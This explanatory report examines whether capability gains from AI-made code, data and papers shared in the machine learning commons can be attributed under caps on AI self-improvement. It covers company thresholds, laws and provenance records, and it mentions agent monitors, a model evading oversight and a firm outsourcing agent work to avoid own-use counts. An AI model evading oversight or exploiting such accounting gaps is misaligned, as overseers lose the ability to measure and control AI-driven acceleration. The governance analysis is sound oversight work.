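# AI-assisted contributions in the shared machine learning research commons, and whether capability gains can be attributed to them

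## What the shared research commons is and what an attribution threshold counts

The research commons is the code, datasets, papers and model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) that machine learning developers release and others may reuse. It includes training libraries, collections of text and solved problems, and complete models that anyone can download. Universities, hobbyists and large AI companies all use it.

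AI systems now produce part of this material. They write code, generate and filter training data, and help people write papers. An AI-made contribution is an item in the commons that an AI system wrote, generated, filtered or materially helped to produce. Some proposals would restrain AI self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the making of better AI systems, by capping how much of a developer's progress may come from AI help with research. Some companies' safety policies contain related thresholds, and the policy plan *A Narrow Path* asks for legal limits on AI that improves AI. AI-made contributions complicate the proposed caps because a developer can keep its own use of AI well within a cap and still receive, through the commons, progress that AI systems made elsewhere.

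### How a developer builds on the work of others

Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models and datasets, hosts more than two million models, according to *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026). The paper compares the reuse of these models to the way programmers build software from ready-made packages, and cites earlier work which found that the links between models are often implicit and poorly tracked. *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026) maps some of these links. The researchers started with 3,988 language models and 12,180 code repositories on GitHub, where programmers publish software. They read the metadata from each model's publisher and followed every base model or training dataset it named until no new names turned up, ending with 708 datasets. This method finds only the links that publishers declared, so it misses an unknown number of others.

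The Allen Institute for AI has documented its own borrowing in unusual detail. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the institute built a family of language models and released the data, code and intermediate versions along with the finished weights, so other developers can now start from its data. For a middle stage of training, the team wanted examples of step-by-step reasoning. They took published maths and programming problems, added annotations, and prompted two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, to write out the reasoning. They also filtered several reasoning datasets that others had already generated with models, and had GPT-4.1 edit another group's dataset, OpenMathReasoning, for clarity and formatting. In a short trial run, training on the edited OpenMathReasoning set raised scores by 5.5 points on one maths benchmark and 8.4 on another.

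AI-made contributions reach a second developer through code, data and papers. The Olmo case is mostly about data. Synthetic data is training data that a model generated, rewrote or labelled, and distillation is training one model on the outputs of another. Published weights are also part of the commons, but they matter here mainly when a developer uses someone else's model to write or label training data.

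The NanoGPT speedrun, an open contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality in the shortest time, is a well-documented public case for code. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, analysed its history. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors posted 77 successive records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. The third record introduced Muon, a new optimizer (the part of a training program that adjusts the weights) invented by people. The developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two frontier-scale models, later adopted it. Four much later records carry joint credit to a person and an AI agent, and METR rates all four as shallow or moderate, below the grade it reserves for ideas that spread widely. METR's history contains no AI-made contribution that was later adopted in a frontier-scale model, as Muon was.

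Papers contribute ideas that readers must then apply. METR sorted the speedrun's records by where the idea came from. Most of the 31-fold improvement in training speed came from borrowed ideas. Techniques that contributors imported directly from a paper or a library multiplied speed by 6.7, ideas they adapted with significant changes by 3.0, and ideas they invented inside the contest by 1.6.

### AI research assistance, capability gains and the compute multiplier

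*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses "AI R&D automation" for any use of AI that accelerates progress in AI research and development. "AI research assistance" has the same broad meaning here. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research and development into four stages where AI can help: choosing research ideas, designing experiments (which includes writing code and producing datasets), running them, and analysing the results.

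That definition covers both an engineer who lets a model finish a line of code and a company that hands whole experiments to AI agents. Toner and colleagues also suggest a much narrower indicator, the fraction of improvements for which an AI system would deserve first authorship. A regulator who adopted the narrow test would ignore much of what the broad one covers, including most papers that people wrote with some AI help.

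A capability gain is an improvement in what a model can do. Benchmark points are a poor unit for it, because five points on one test may be worth far more than five on another. Researchers therefore often convert gains into training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, give a four-step procedure:

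1. Train a model as efficiently as possible with an amount of compute *C*, without the improvement, and record its performance *p*.
2. Train with the same compute *C* and with the improvement, and record the new performance *p\**.
3. Estimate the compute *C′* that would have been necessary to reach *p\** without the improvement.
4. Divide: the gain is *C′/C*.

Davidson and colleagues call the result the compute-equivalent gain, though it is more commonly called the compute multiplier. Suppose a model trained with 100 units of compute scores 60, and a better dataset raises the score to 64. If the model would have needed 125 units to reach 64 with the old dataset, the better dataset's multiplier is 1.25.

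In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that every frontier AI company regularly finds many compute multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes one of about 2, and occasionally one of about 10. Davidson and colleagues point out that a technique with a multiplier of 5 on one benchmark may be less useful overall than five times the compute, because many techniques help in only one domain, while extra training compute tends to help across domains.

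A multiplier also shows the size of a gain but not its cause. Chan and colleagues list this among the limits of compute efficiency as a measure. A developer may need less compute this year because of better algorithms, better data or larger training runs, and the measured improvement looks the same in each case. An attribution threshold is a rule triggered when the part of a capability gain credited to AI research help exceeds a set size, so applying it requires someone to judge how much of the gain came from that help.

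A developer's gains from AI are either own-use gains, which come from AI systems it used itself, or inherited gains, which come from AI-made contributions that others produced. In *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, Kahn (2026) reported for *Fortune* that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an AI agent run 700 experiments on the training code of a small language model over two days. The agent found 20 changes that shortened training, and the same changes gave an 11% speed-up on a somewhat larger model. The improvement is an own-use gain for Karpathy but an inherited gain for a developer who copies the 20 changes. Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, ran the same kind of loop overnight on his company's data and reported a 19% performance gain. That is also an own-use gain, even though he borrowed the method.

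In the Olmo case, the categories overlap within a single item. The Allen Institute directed GPT-4.1's edits itself, so they count as own use, but the dataset being edited came from outside. To the extent that an AI system had helped make that dataset, part of its value was inherited, and there is no obvious way to divide the credit using one benchmark score.

### Developer D: an invented example

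Developer D does not exist, and its numbers serve only to make the arithmetic visible. D is training a new model and takes three things from the commons:

- a training routine that an AI agent wrote, with a multiplier of 1.10 (about the size of Karpathy's speed-up);
- a public dataset that another firm's model filtered for quality, with a multiplier of 1.25;
- a training schedule, the plan for how the settings change as training goes on, from a paper whose human authors had AI help, with a multiplier of 1.05.

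D's engineers also use AI systems in their own work, which multiplies the gain by a further 1.15. The inherited gain is 1.10 × 1.25 × 1.05, or about 1.44, and D's own use brings the total to about 1.66. On a logarithmic scale, where multipliers add, nearly three quarters of the total gain came from outside D. None of the four multipliers is large by Amodei's standard.

Now suppose a regulator sets the limit at 1.5. Whether D has broken it depends on the way of counting.

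| What the regulator counts | Calculation | Result | Limit of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D's own use only | 1.15 | 1.15 | Met |
| Own use and everything inherited | 1.15 × 1.10 × 1.25 × 1.05 | about 1.66 | Broken |
| Own use and inherited, minus what people would soon have produced anyway | 1.66 ÷ (1.20 × 1.05) | about 1.32 | Met |

The last row depends on a counterfactual, a judgement about what would have happened without the AI-made contributions. The calculation assumes that people working without AI would have published the same schedule and a dataset worth 1.20 within the same year, but no comparable training routine. It also assumes that D's own engineers would have found no substitute for their AI tools. D would then have had a gain of 1.26 without AI, and AI accounts only for the rest. The result depends mostly on the assumption about the dataset. If the human-made version had been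 worth less than about 1.05, D would have exceeded the limit by this count too.

Amodei's argument about DeepSeek gives some reason to take the subtraction seriously. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had released a strong model with a low reported training cost. Amodei expected other laboratories to adopt any of its efficiency methods that they had not already discovered. He also argued that American companies would soon match the cost reduction without copying anyone, because they were on the same trend. If many groups are close to the same discovery, removing one group's version delays the others only a little. However, his argument concerns discoveries in general, while the third way of counting depends on what *people* would have found. Once the rival groups also do their research with AI, the fact that they would soon have made a discovery is no evidence that unaided people would have.

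Multiplying the gains is also less reliable than the table makes it look. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured a set of training improvements one at a time and then together, against an older type of language model. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a combined factor of 21.7, but the measured factor was 7.9. If D's four gains overlapped as heavily (in proportion, on a logarithmic scale), the total would fall from 1.66 to about 1.41, and D would meet the limit even with everything counted. But a routine, a dataset and a schedule might not overlap that much. Gundlach and colleagues also found that the advantage of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, over its predecessor grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold as they raised the quality target. A limit of 1.5 therefore means little until the regulator fixes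 the baseline and the scale of training at which D must measure.

### Two questions and four answers

It is unclear whether anyone can trace an inherited gain. To count 1.44 against D, a regulator would have to know that AI systems helped make the three borrowed items, and would need a believable figure for what each one added. It is also unclear whether rules on single developers can deal with such gains, because the firms that published the routine, the dataset and the paper may each be below their own limits, as D is when the regulator counts only its own use, while all of them could be getting faster together.

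People who accept that AI-made contributions flow through the commons can hold four views of what a rule should do about them. The first is that each developer should answer only for its own use of AI, because that is the part it controls and can report. Those who think this leaves too large a gap would track AI contributions across organisations and count inherited gains towards the developer that benefits, which requires some system of accounts for shared items. A third view is that a rule should limit the combined pace of the field rather than focus on any single developer. The fourth is that the commons should stay open, with no special restriction on AI-made work, because free exchange of research is worth more than the control a restriction would provide.

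## The case for holding each developer to its own use of AI

A regulator who counted only developer D's own use of AI would record a gain of 1.15 and take no action against D. Supporters of this method base their case on what D can control. D decides which AI systems its engineers run, on which tasks and with how much computing power, and it can cut back when it nears a limit. It cannot control whether another firm used a model to filter a dataset last year, and it may not know that a model was used. If a rule counted that dataset's contribution towards D's gain, D could suddenly exceed its limit because someone else had published useful work.

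Supporters can also answer the complaint that an own-use rule leaves inherited gains uncounted. Every inherited gain began as somebody's own use of AI. The AI agent that wrote D's training routine worked for another developer. If the rule covers that developer, the regulator has already counted the routine, and adding it to D's total would count it twice.

This answer has merit, but it needs a rule that covers every producer, including hobbyists and firms abroad. It also needs the producer's account to reflect the item's value, which seems unlikely. If 50 developers copy a routine with a multiplier of 1.10, 50 models improve, but the regulator sees only one gain of 1.10, at the producer.

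### What a developer can record and an auditor can check

Anthropic, which develops Claude, has released unusually detailed figures on its own use of AI. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describes an index that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement in a task) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt under human oversight. Anthropic put 26% of its measured AI research and development at AL4 in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. About 30,000 agents ran at once on its most-used internal platform, where an automatic monitor checked their actions before they took effect. The monitor blocked roughly one in 47,000 of the more than a billion decisions agents made in August.

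Anthropic also plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development work, according to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the July edition of its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Outsiders can inspect records like these if the company allows it. METR, the evaluator that analysed the NanoGPT speedrun, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), it had access to data on training and compute, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff. An auditor who visited D could learn far less about D's inherited gains, because any records of how the borrowed dataset was made are at another firm.

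It is much easier to establish how much AI a company uses than how much faster the company moves as a result. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its model Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, relying partly on a survey of its staff. METR reviewed the argument and found that the survey provided little evidence, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed with the conclusion, based on other evidence that included its own evaluations. In staff polls from October, users of the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, according to Infobae, because people put little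 effort into them and because one person's productivity is different from the speed of a whole company.

The argument from records therefore works best for a rule that limits the use of AI, such as a ban on agents that run experiments without supervision. Limiting the own-use gain still requires judging what the company would have achieved without AI.

### Anthropic's threshold, version by version

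Anthropic added a threshold for AI research to its policy in October 2024 and split it into two levels in March 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). The lower level covered AI that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. The higher level covered AI that could cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling", meaning growth in training compute after allowing for better methods.

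The 2025 text tied the higher level to the world's most capable model, regardless of who built it. A model would reach the level if Anthropic observed or projected effective compute growing as much in one year as it had in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024, or roughly 1,000-fold. Anthropic estimated that effective compute grew about 35-fold in an average year, the product of 4.2 from more compute, 2.8 from better algorithms and 3 from improvements made after training.

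This measure would have counted inherited gains in full, along with gains from every other source. More chips or a good human idea would have raised it just as automated research would. If a rival had built the leading model, Anthropic's own use of AI might have had no effect on the number. The general description of the level did refer to an AI's ability to *cause* the acceleration, but the specific test did not check the cause.

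Version 3.0, from February 2026, described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean a doubling of progress or a doubling of researchers' productivity. Anthropic chose the first reading in April. The new text, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), gives two ways to meet the threshold:

1. Anthropic's models could fully substitute for all its research scientists and research engineers, at no more than five times the cost.
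2. Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities overall to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to AI research. It must also be plausible that the automation of research or engineering accounts for much of the doubling, so that the trend could lead to still greater acceleration.

To illustrate a doubling in the rate of progress, Anthropic starts with a baseline year in which compute grows 3-fold and algorithms become 3 times as efficient, for a 9-fold gain. At double the rate, two such years of progress happen in one, for an 81-fold gain. Doubling researchers' productivity, which is an input to progress, does not necessarily double the rate.

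The first route requires the models to be Anthropic's own, but the second requires "automation of research and/or engineering" without specifying whose. Anthropic's list of causes that would not qualify includes more staff, more compute and a general rise in productivity, but not outside research. Read literally, the test would cover a company whose progress doubled because its rivals had automated their laboratories and kept publishing. The baseline supports this reading because it is the pace without significant AI contributions to AI research, which would exclude other people's AI contributions too. Anthropic probably did not have this case in mind, since the threshold opens with AI systems that can do the work of large research teams, but the wording does not rule it out.

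In July, version 3.4 made it harder to qualify by the second route. Progress must now also be double the fastest rate that Anthropic has observed over at least three generations of models without significant AI contributions. Continued progress must also seem *likely* to bring greater acceleration, whereas the April text required only that it could. Anthropic explains the change with a hypothetical case in which overall AI progress is steady or slowing but still far faster than it would be without AI tools. It decided that this case should not count because the trend might simply continue.

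Suppose a developer used to improve 9-fold a year with human researchers only. Good ideas have since become scarcer, so people alone would now manage a 3-fold gain, and AI brings it back up to 9. The April text could cover this developer, because 9-fold is double the rate of 3-fold, but the July text does not, because double the old rate would be 81-fold. AI contributions that come through the commons could likewise replace a large part of human research without meeting the July threshold, provided the total pace did not rise.

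### How Anthropic and METR applied it

In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of the two older levels, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective assessments than it would like. In a post on version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) wrote that several models had clearly approached one threshold or another, and that it could not tell whether they had passed it.

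According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speed-up in 2025, though it believed its models had become a key reason why the faster trend continued. METR read the unredacted version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards "not yet" on whether the models had crossed it by that date.

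Three more estimates followed. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* cites a speed-up of at least 1.5 from the system card for Claude Opus 5.5. (A system card is the safety document that a company publishes with a model, and RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.) The card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. In a separate report of 5 November, METR included models that Anthropic had not released and estimated 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from that report and the policy's text that Anthropic had already crossed the policy's threshold.

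On 9 November, Anthropic wrote in the card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, and called the assessment uncertain. The next day, it announced in a filing for its stock market listing that the company had met the threshold. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible. The card is about one model, while the filing rests on the company's overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models. The policy allows this, because an expected doubling is enough. But readers cannot check the forecast, since the filing does not specify which models Anthropic means, how much acceleration it expects or when.

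None of these judgements required an exact figure for AI's share. Under Anthropic's text, it is enough that the automation of research plausibly explains much of the doubling, which is a far easier test than a cap on the gain credited to AI. METR's best guess is that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from AI. If that means 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, AI accounts for a speed-up of about 1.7 times.

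METR's reasoning for the 80% figure is only partly public. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR also reasoned that new staff, a trove of data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it had lasted so long. Anthropic redacted most of the remaining reasoning.

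Accounts of the 80% also differ on whose AI was responsible. Rodriguez attributes it to Anthropic's use of "its own AI". Infobae refers to the use of AI in general, and The Indian Express quotes METR as saying that most of the acceleration "is due to AI". If Rodriguez is right, own use explains most of the acceleration at one leading company, and a rule about own use would cover most of what people worry about there. This may be the best empirical support for the view, but it would not apply to a smaller developer like D, which gets most of its gain from others.

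The redactions are a problem for a view that relies on audits, because the public has to trust METR's judgement about evidence it cannot see. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". Anthropic thus expects that what it publishes about its AI-assisted research would speed up other developers, and a rule limited to each developer's own use of AI would not cover that effect.

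Crossing the threshold does not require Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic plans stronger security, closer monitoring of its own development and more thorough tests of its models' behaviour. An outside reviewer must also examine any heavily redacted risk report on models this capable. Anthropic commits to delaying development only in certain situations, such as when it has a significant lead and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It says its stricter recommendations are for the whole industry and will not promise to follow them alone.

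### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's thresholds for self-improvement depend more clearly on what its own models can do. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" level if its effect, relative to a 2024 baseline, is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. The "Critical" level requires fully automated AI research, shown either by a superhuman research agent or by a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

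The "High" test concerns the help a model gives OpenAI's staff, so an inherited gain does not count toward it. Such a gain could distort the time measure under "Critical", since a laboratory that uses good datasets from elsewhere will also finish its next model sooner. An assessor would have to subtract the inherited part before attributing the speedup to the model, and the framework gives no method for doing so.

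Google DeepMind took a different approach in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. One level applies to a model that people can use, or have used, to make AI development substantially faster than it was in 2020–2024, for example twice as fast. The other applies to a model that can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at comparable cost.

The acceleration level does not depend on who uses the model. If outside developers used a Google model to write training code and published it, and AI progress doubled as a result, Google's model would meet the description even though the gain went elsewhere. The company that supplied the AI would then be responsible, whereas an own-use rule would hold the developer that ran it responsible. This also matters for D, because its engineers may well rent their AI tools from a larger company.

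### A Narrow Path and the exemption for trivial help

*A Narrow Path*, which the campaign group ControlAI published in 2024, goes further than any of the company policies. It would ban AI systems from playing a major role in improving other AI systems, but would exempt trivial help. The ban fits the case for own-use rules well because it applies to an activity. An inspector can look for agents that design experiments or edit training code without measuring a compute multiplier or working out what each agent added.

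Critics object that the line between major and trivial help is too vague. Accepting a suggested line of code is presumably permitted and handing a company's experiments to agents is not, but most current work is somewhere in between. For example, a model may draft a function that a person then rewrites, or remove half of a dataset using rules a person chose.

The authors reply by defining "found systems" as programs produced by mathematical optimisation, such as training, rather than written by hand. Language models are found systems, while compilers and spreadsheets are not. The ban is aimed at found systems that improve other found systems, so developers can keep using ordinary software tools. This settles which tools the ban covers. But a language model that completes one line of code is as much a found system as one that runs a laboratory, so the amount of help still needs its own test.

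If everyone obeyed the ban, the commons would contain few new items in which AI had played a major part, so developers would inherit few gains from such work. Trivial AI help would still accumulate, as would AI-assisted contributions from countries that did not adopt the ban.

### What current laws require

Company frameworks of this kind served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. All three laws place their duties on the company that develops a model, and none contains an attribution threshold.

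SB 53 applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Those above the revenue threshold must publish a framework for catastrophic risks, including risks from the internal use of their own frontier models. The internal-use requirement concerns dangers such as a model evading oversight, not the speed of research. The law does not require developers to report whether AI helped make the code, data or papers they took from others.

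As a side effect, the compute threshold lets a developer that borrows well from shared research build a model as capable as the regulated ones without being covered by the law. For example, D's inherited gain of 1.44 lets it match a model trained with 10^26 operations while using only about 7 × 10^25.

Another California law, AB 2013, is more relevant. It requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data and state whether they used synthetic data generation in development, but it does not require them to estimate what the data contributed.

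The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered models that a developer had distilled from a frontier model, if the compute for the new model cost more than $5 million. Such a rule can apply to a developer because it used one kind of AI-made input, the outputs of another company's model, to train its own. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's.

European rules require the most detail about data. The European Commission's 2025 template for public summaries of training content has a section on synthetic data that the provider generated or had others generate for it, including the models involved. The provider lists large public datasets by name in a different section. If D had filtered its dataset with a model itself, a reader might learn something about AI's role from the summary. But D took the dataset from the commons, so the summary would include the dataset's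 name and quite possibly no mention of AI.

### Developer D under each wording

Company thresholds concern a rate of progress, so applying them to D requires a baseline. Suppose that, without AI contributions from anyone, D would have made the 9-fold yearly gain in Anthropic's example, and that its four multipliers all arrived within the year. D then achieves about a 15-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, that is 1.23 times the baseline rate, or 1.06 times if the regulator counts only D's own use of AI. The table treats D as if it had adopted each company's policy for itself.

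| Rule | D's three borrowed items | Result for D |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Matter only if they speed up the world's leading model | Depends on whether that model's yearly growth doubles, whoever built it |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Count, on a literal reading | Not met: 1.23 times the baseline rate, where 2 is necessary |
| OpenAI, April 2025, "High" | Do not count | Depends on how much D's model helps D's own staff |
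| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Count towards the models that helped make them | Borrowing alone does not meet it |
| *A Narrow Path* | The ban falls on those who used AI to make them | D's own engineers may break it if their AI tools do more than trivial work |
| SB 53 | No duty to report AI involvement | Borrowing may keep D below the compute threshold |
| EU template | The dataset appears by name | D describes only the synthetic data it made or commissioned |

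D is far below the threshold in Anthropic's version 3.4 under either way of counting, although it exceeded the hypothetical cap of 1.5 when the regulator counted everything. The way of counting would matter more if D borrowed more from the commons. To double its rate of progress, D would need AI contributions worth a total factor of 9. If its own use stayed at 1.15, the commons would have to supply a factor of about 7.8. A regulator who counted only D's own use would still record 1.06, even though D's rate of progress had doubled.

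## The case for following AI contributions across organisations

Supporters of a wider count would add inherited gains to each developer's total, no matter who produced them, so that a doubling like D's would always be recorded.

They argue that the own-use rule treats identical help differently. Suppose D's own engineers have an AI agent write the training routine. D's own-use gain rises from 1.15 to 1.15 × 1.10, or about 1.27. If another firm runs the same agent and publishes the same routine, D's own-use gain stays at 1.15, although the code and its effect on D's model are the same. The rule therefore restricts AI help within a company, but once the result is published, it does not restrict other companies that use it.

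A company such as D could take advantage of this by paying an outside laboratory to run agents and publish whatever they find. A regulator could ban such arrangements, but would have to tell them apart from ordinary open research, which looks much the same from outside.

Supporters of own-use rules reply that the producer has already counted the routine. That count would be enough to measure how much research AI systems do. But limiting how far AI help with research raises any one model's capability also requires information about D's model, which the producer's account doesn't include.

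To count inherited gains, D would have to know which borrowed items AI systems helped make. It would depend on provenance records, the information attached to an item about who or what produced it and from which inputs.

### Records in shared code

Programmers change shared code through commits, each with a message that stays in the project's history. Some messages contain a disclosure marker, an explicit statement of AI involvement. "Co-Authored-By" lines began as a way for people to share credit, and some coding tools now add their own names this way. "Assisted-by" lines name a tool that helped a human author.

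The Linux kernel project, which develops the core of the Linux operating system, tried to make the second kind standard. In early 2026, its *AI Coding Assistants* documentation asked contributors to name the AI tool, the model version and any specialised analysis tools. The stated purpose was to help track AI's changing role in development, which is fairly close to what a regulator would want.

On 8 October the kernel's senior maintainers agreed to drop the required tag, which only about a tenth of recent patches carried, according to Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026). Jeff Layton of Red Hat had argued in July that not everyone followed the rule, that the tag advertised proprietary products, and that nobody had explained why the kernel needed the data. By November the Linux kernel documentation no longer had a section on attribution. The maintainers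 suggested that contributors mention AI use in the cover letter, a note to reviewers that accompanies a set of patches. This note usually stays on the mailing list, so a developer who later copies the code may never see it.

Kernel developers also disagreed about what a tag should contain. Christian Brauner proposed replacing the tool and version with the word "LLM". Corbet (2026), who maintains the documentation, circulated the proposal and mentioned that at least one maintainer already removed the tags from patches. In reply, Konstantin Ryabitsev showed that an agent could easily add a note on how it had been used, such as for design, code generation or tests. Such a note would help D more than a model's name would, since an AI system that designed a routine probably contributed more to the gain than one that wrote its tests.

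Theodore Ts'o, whom Carvalho Chehab (2026) quotes, opposed requiring the model's name because some developers might be using unreleased products with secret names. A regulator worried about AI self-improvement would especially want to know about these models, which is a separate reason the name matters.

An attribution threshold would at least give the data a purpose. One contributor to the Linux kernel mailing list (2026) opposed collecting information without a clear reason, but was willing to reconsider if one appeared. However, a threshold might also make people less willing to disclose AI assistance. A developer near the threshold would prefer items without an AI marker, so a maintainer who wanted more users would have a reason to omit the marker.

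A regulator could reverse the incentive by treating unmarked items as AI-made unless the producer stated otherwise. Such a rule would need a tag like the "Not-assisted-by" one that Thomas Gleixner half-jokingly suggested for the kernel at the October meeting, and some way to catch false claims.

Other projects have made different choices. LLVM, a widely used set of tools for building compilers, adopted an AI policy partly because some stakeholders had asked whether it contained AI-generated content, according to the change log for *Add a section on AI-generated content to the developer policy* (2024). The current policy asks contributors to label substantial AI-generated content to help reviewers, "not to track which parts of LLVM are generated". Debian, which maintains another large collection of free software, voted in August to encourage disclosure without requiring it, according to Help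 Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary* (2026). The desktop project COSMIC used to require disclosure and now bans AI-generated contributions. Linuxiac's *COSMIC Stops Accepting LLM-Generated Content in Pull Requests* gives the extra work for reviewers as the main reason.

Two projects are closer to D's work. Llama Stack, a toolkit for building applications on language models, requires contributors to disclose any AI help and its extent. Many of the changes people propose to PyTorch, one of the main libraries for training models, are now AI-authored, according to PyTorch (2026).

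D could not expect all these projects to use a common format, or even to have a policy. *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* (Carter, 2026) reports a survey in which 35% of open-source projects had a policy permitting AI-assisted contributions, 10% banned them, and 32% had no policy and no plan to write one.

The Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software, has made a recommendation that is much more useful for D. It wants contributors to record the AI system's name, version and role in the commit log in a machine-readable form, and to archive the prompts, according to Help Net Security's *Best practices for AI in open-source work* (2026). The Conservancy considers disclosure a moral duty and treats the prompts as part of the source code that users should receive. D could use these records to see what a person asked for and what the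 AI system supplied, but not how much the result improved a model.

### Records for packages, models, datasets and papers

Outside individual commits, the main records cover whole products or publications.

| Record | What it captures | Original purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Software bill of materials | A program's components, their suppliers and versions, and how they depend on each other | Finding insecure components and checking licences |
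| AI bill of materials | The same kind of list, extended to models and training datasets | Security and compliance for AI products |
| Model card | Intended uses, test results and training data, and often the base model | Helping users decide whether a model suits their needs |
| Dataset card | Where the data came from and how its makers collected and labelled it | Helping users choose data and notice its biases |
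| 2025 checklist of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference | Whether a language model was an important, original or non-standard part of the core method | Transparent and reproducible research |
| 2023 policy of arXiv, which hosts research papers before formal review | Significant use of AI tools that generate text | Accurate reporting of methods, with human authors responsible |

Bills of materials are good for tracing an item's inputs because they list what each component depends on. But they usually identify a component's supplier without stating whether a person or an AI system wrote the component. Dataset cards on Hugging Face are more informative because they have optional fields for source datasets and for whether machines produced the labels.

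Conference rules don't require authors to disclose much of the AI help that a ledger would need to record. The NeurIPS checklist exempts help with writing and editing, which seems harmless, but authors might also not mention a model that wrote ordinary experiment code if they did not consider it an important part of the method.

The European Commission's (2025) template for public summaries has a field for naming the models a new model is based on, with links to their summaries where available. A reader can therefore trace some models back through several generations. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the summaries should help rightsholders find out what providers used as training content. For that purpose, the summaries need to describe the data but not its effect on performance.

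Attributing capability gains is not the stated purpose of any of these records, and none has a standard field for what an item adds to another developer's model. Using them for an attribution threshold would be new, and their maintainers do not appear to have proposed it.

### A ledger for D

D would have to combine the records into a ledger, a list of its gains from AI-made contributions. It could build one in five steps:

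1. **List the items.** D writes down everything it newly adopted from the commons: the routine, the dataset and the schedule. Libraries that it already used for the baseline model stay out, because they cannot explain the gain over that model.
2. **Mark AI involvement.** A co-author line identifies the agent that wrote the routine, the dataset's card names the model that filtered it, and the paper has a statement about AI help. D is lucky, since any of the three records could have been missing.
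3. **Follow each item's inputs.** A dataset that people assembled by hand may contain solutions that a model wrote. Following the inputs also shows where items overlap. If the routine already included the schedule as its default setting, and D had measured the 1.10 with that setting on, D would have to remove the separate entry of 1.05. Its inherited gain would fall from about 1.44 to 1.38.
4. **Assign a multiplier.** D trains small models with and without each item and estimates the difference in compute. It also needs a rule for partial credit, because people wrote the paper with AI help. The simplest rule credits the whole gain to AI whenever the help was material. A rule that gave AI half the credit, on a logarithmic scale, would reduce the schedule's entry from 1.05 to about 1.025.
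5. **Apply a minimum size.** D drops any item with a multiplier below, say, 1.02. All three of its items stay in.

Steps 1 and 5 are bookkeeping, whereas step 4 requires measurements that may not be reliable at the scale of a full training run.

Suppose a second developer, E, adopts the same routine. E takes nothing else from the commons, and its own use of AI is worth 1.20. Neither developer has overlapping items, and both use the simple rule of full credit.

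| Entry | D's ledger | E's ledger |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written routine | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| AI-filtered dataset | 1.25 | none |
| AI-assisted schedule | 1.05 | none |
| Own use of AI | 1.15 | 1.20 |
| Total | about 1.66 | 1.32 |

Under a limit of 1.5 per developer, D is over and E is under. Both must count the routine at its full 1.10, because it improved both models by that much. If they split it, each would count about 1.05, and that share would shrink with every new user. With 50 developers, each would count less than 1.002. The most widely shared AI-made improvements would then barely count toward the limit, which is the opposite of what supporters want.

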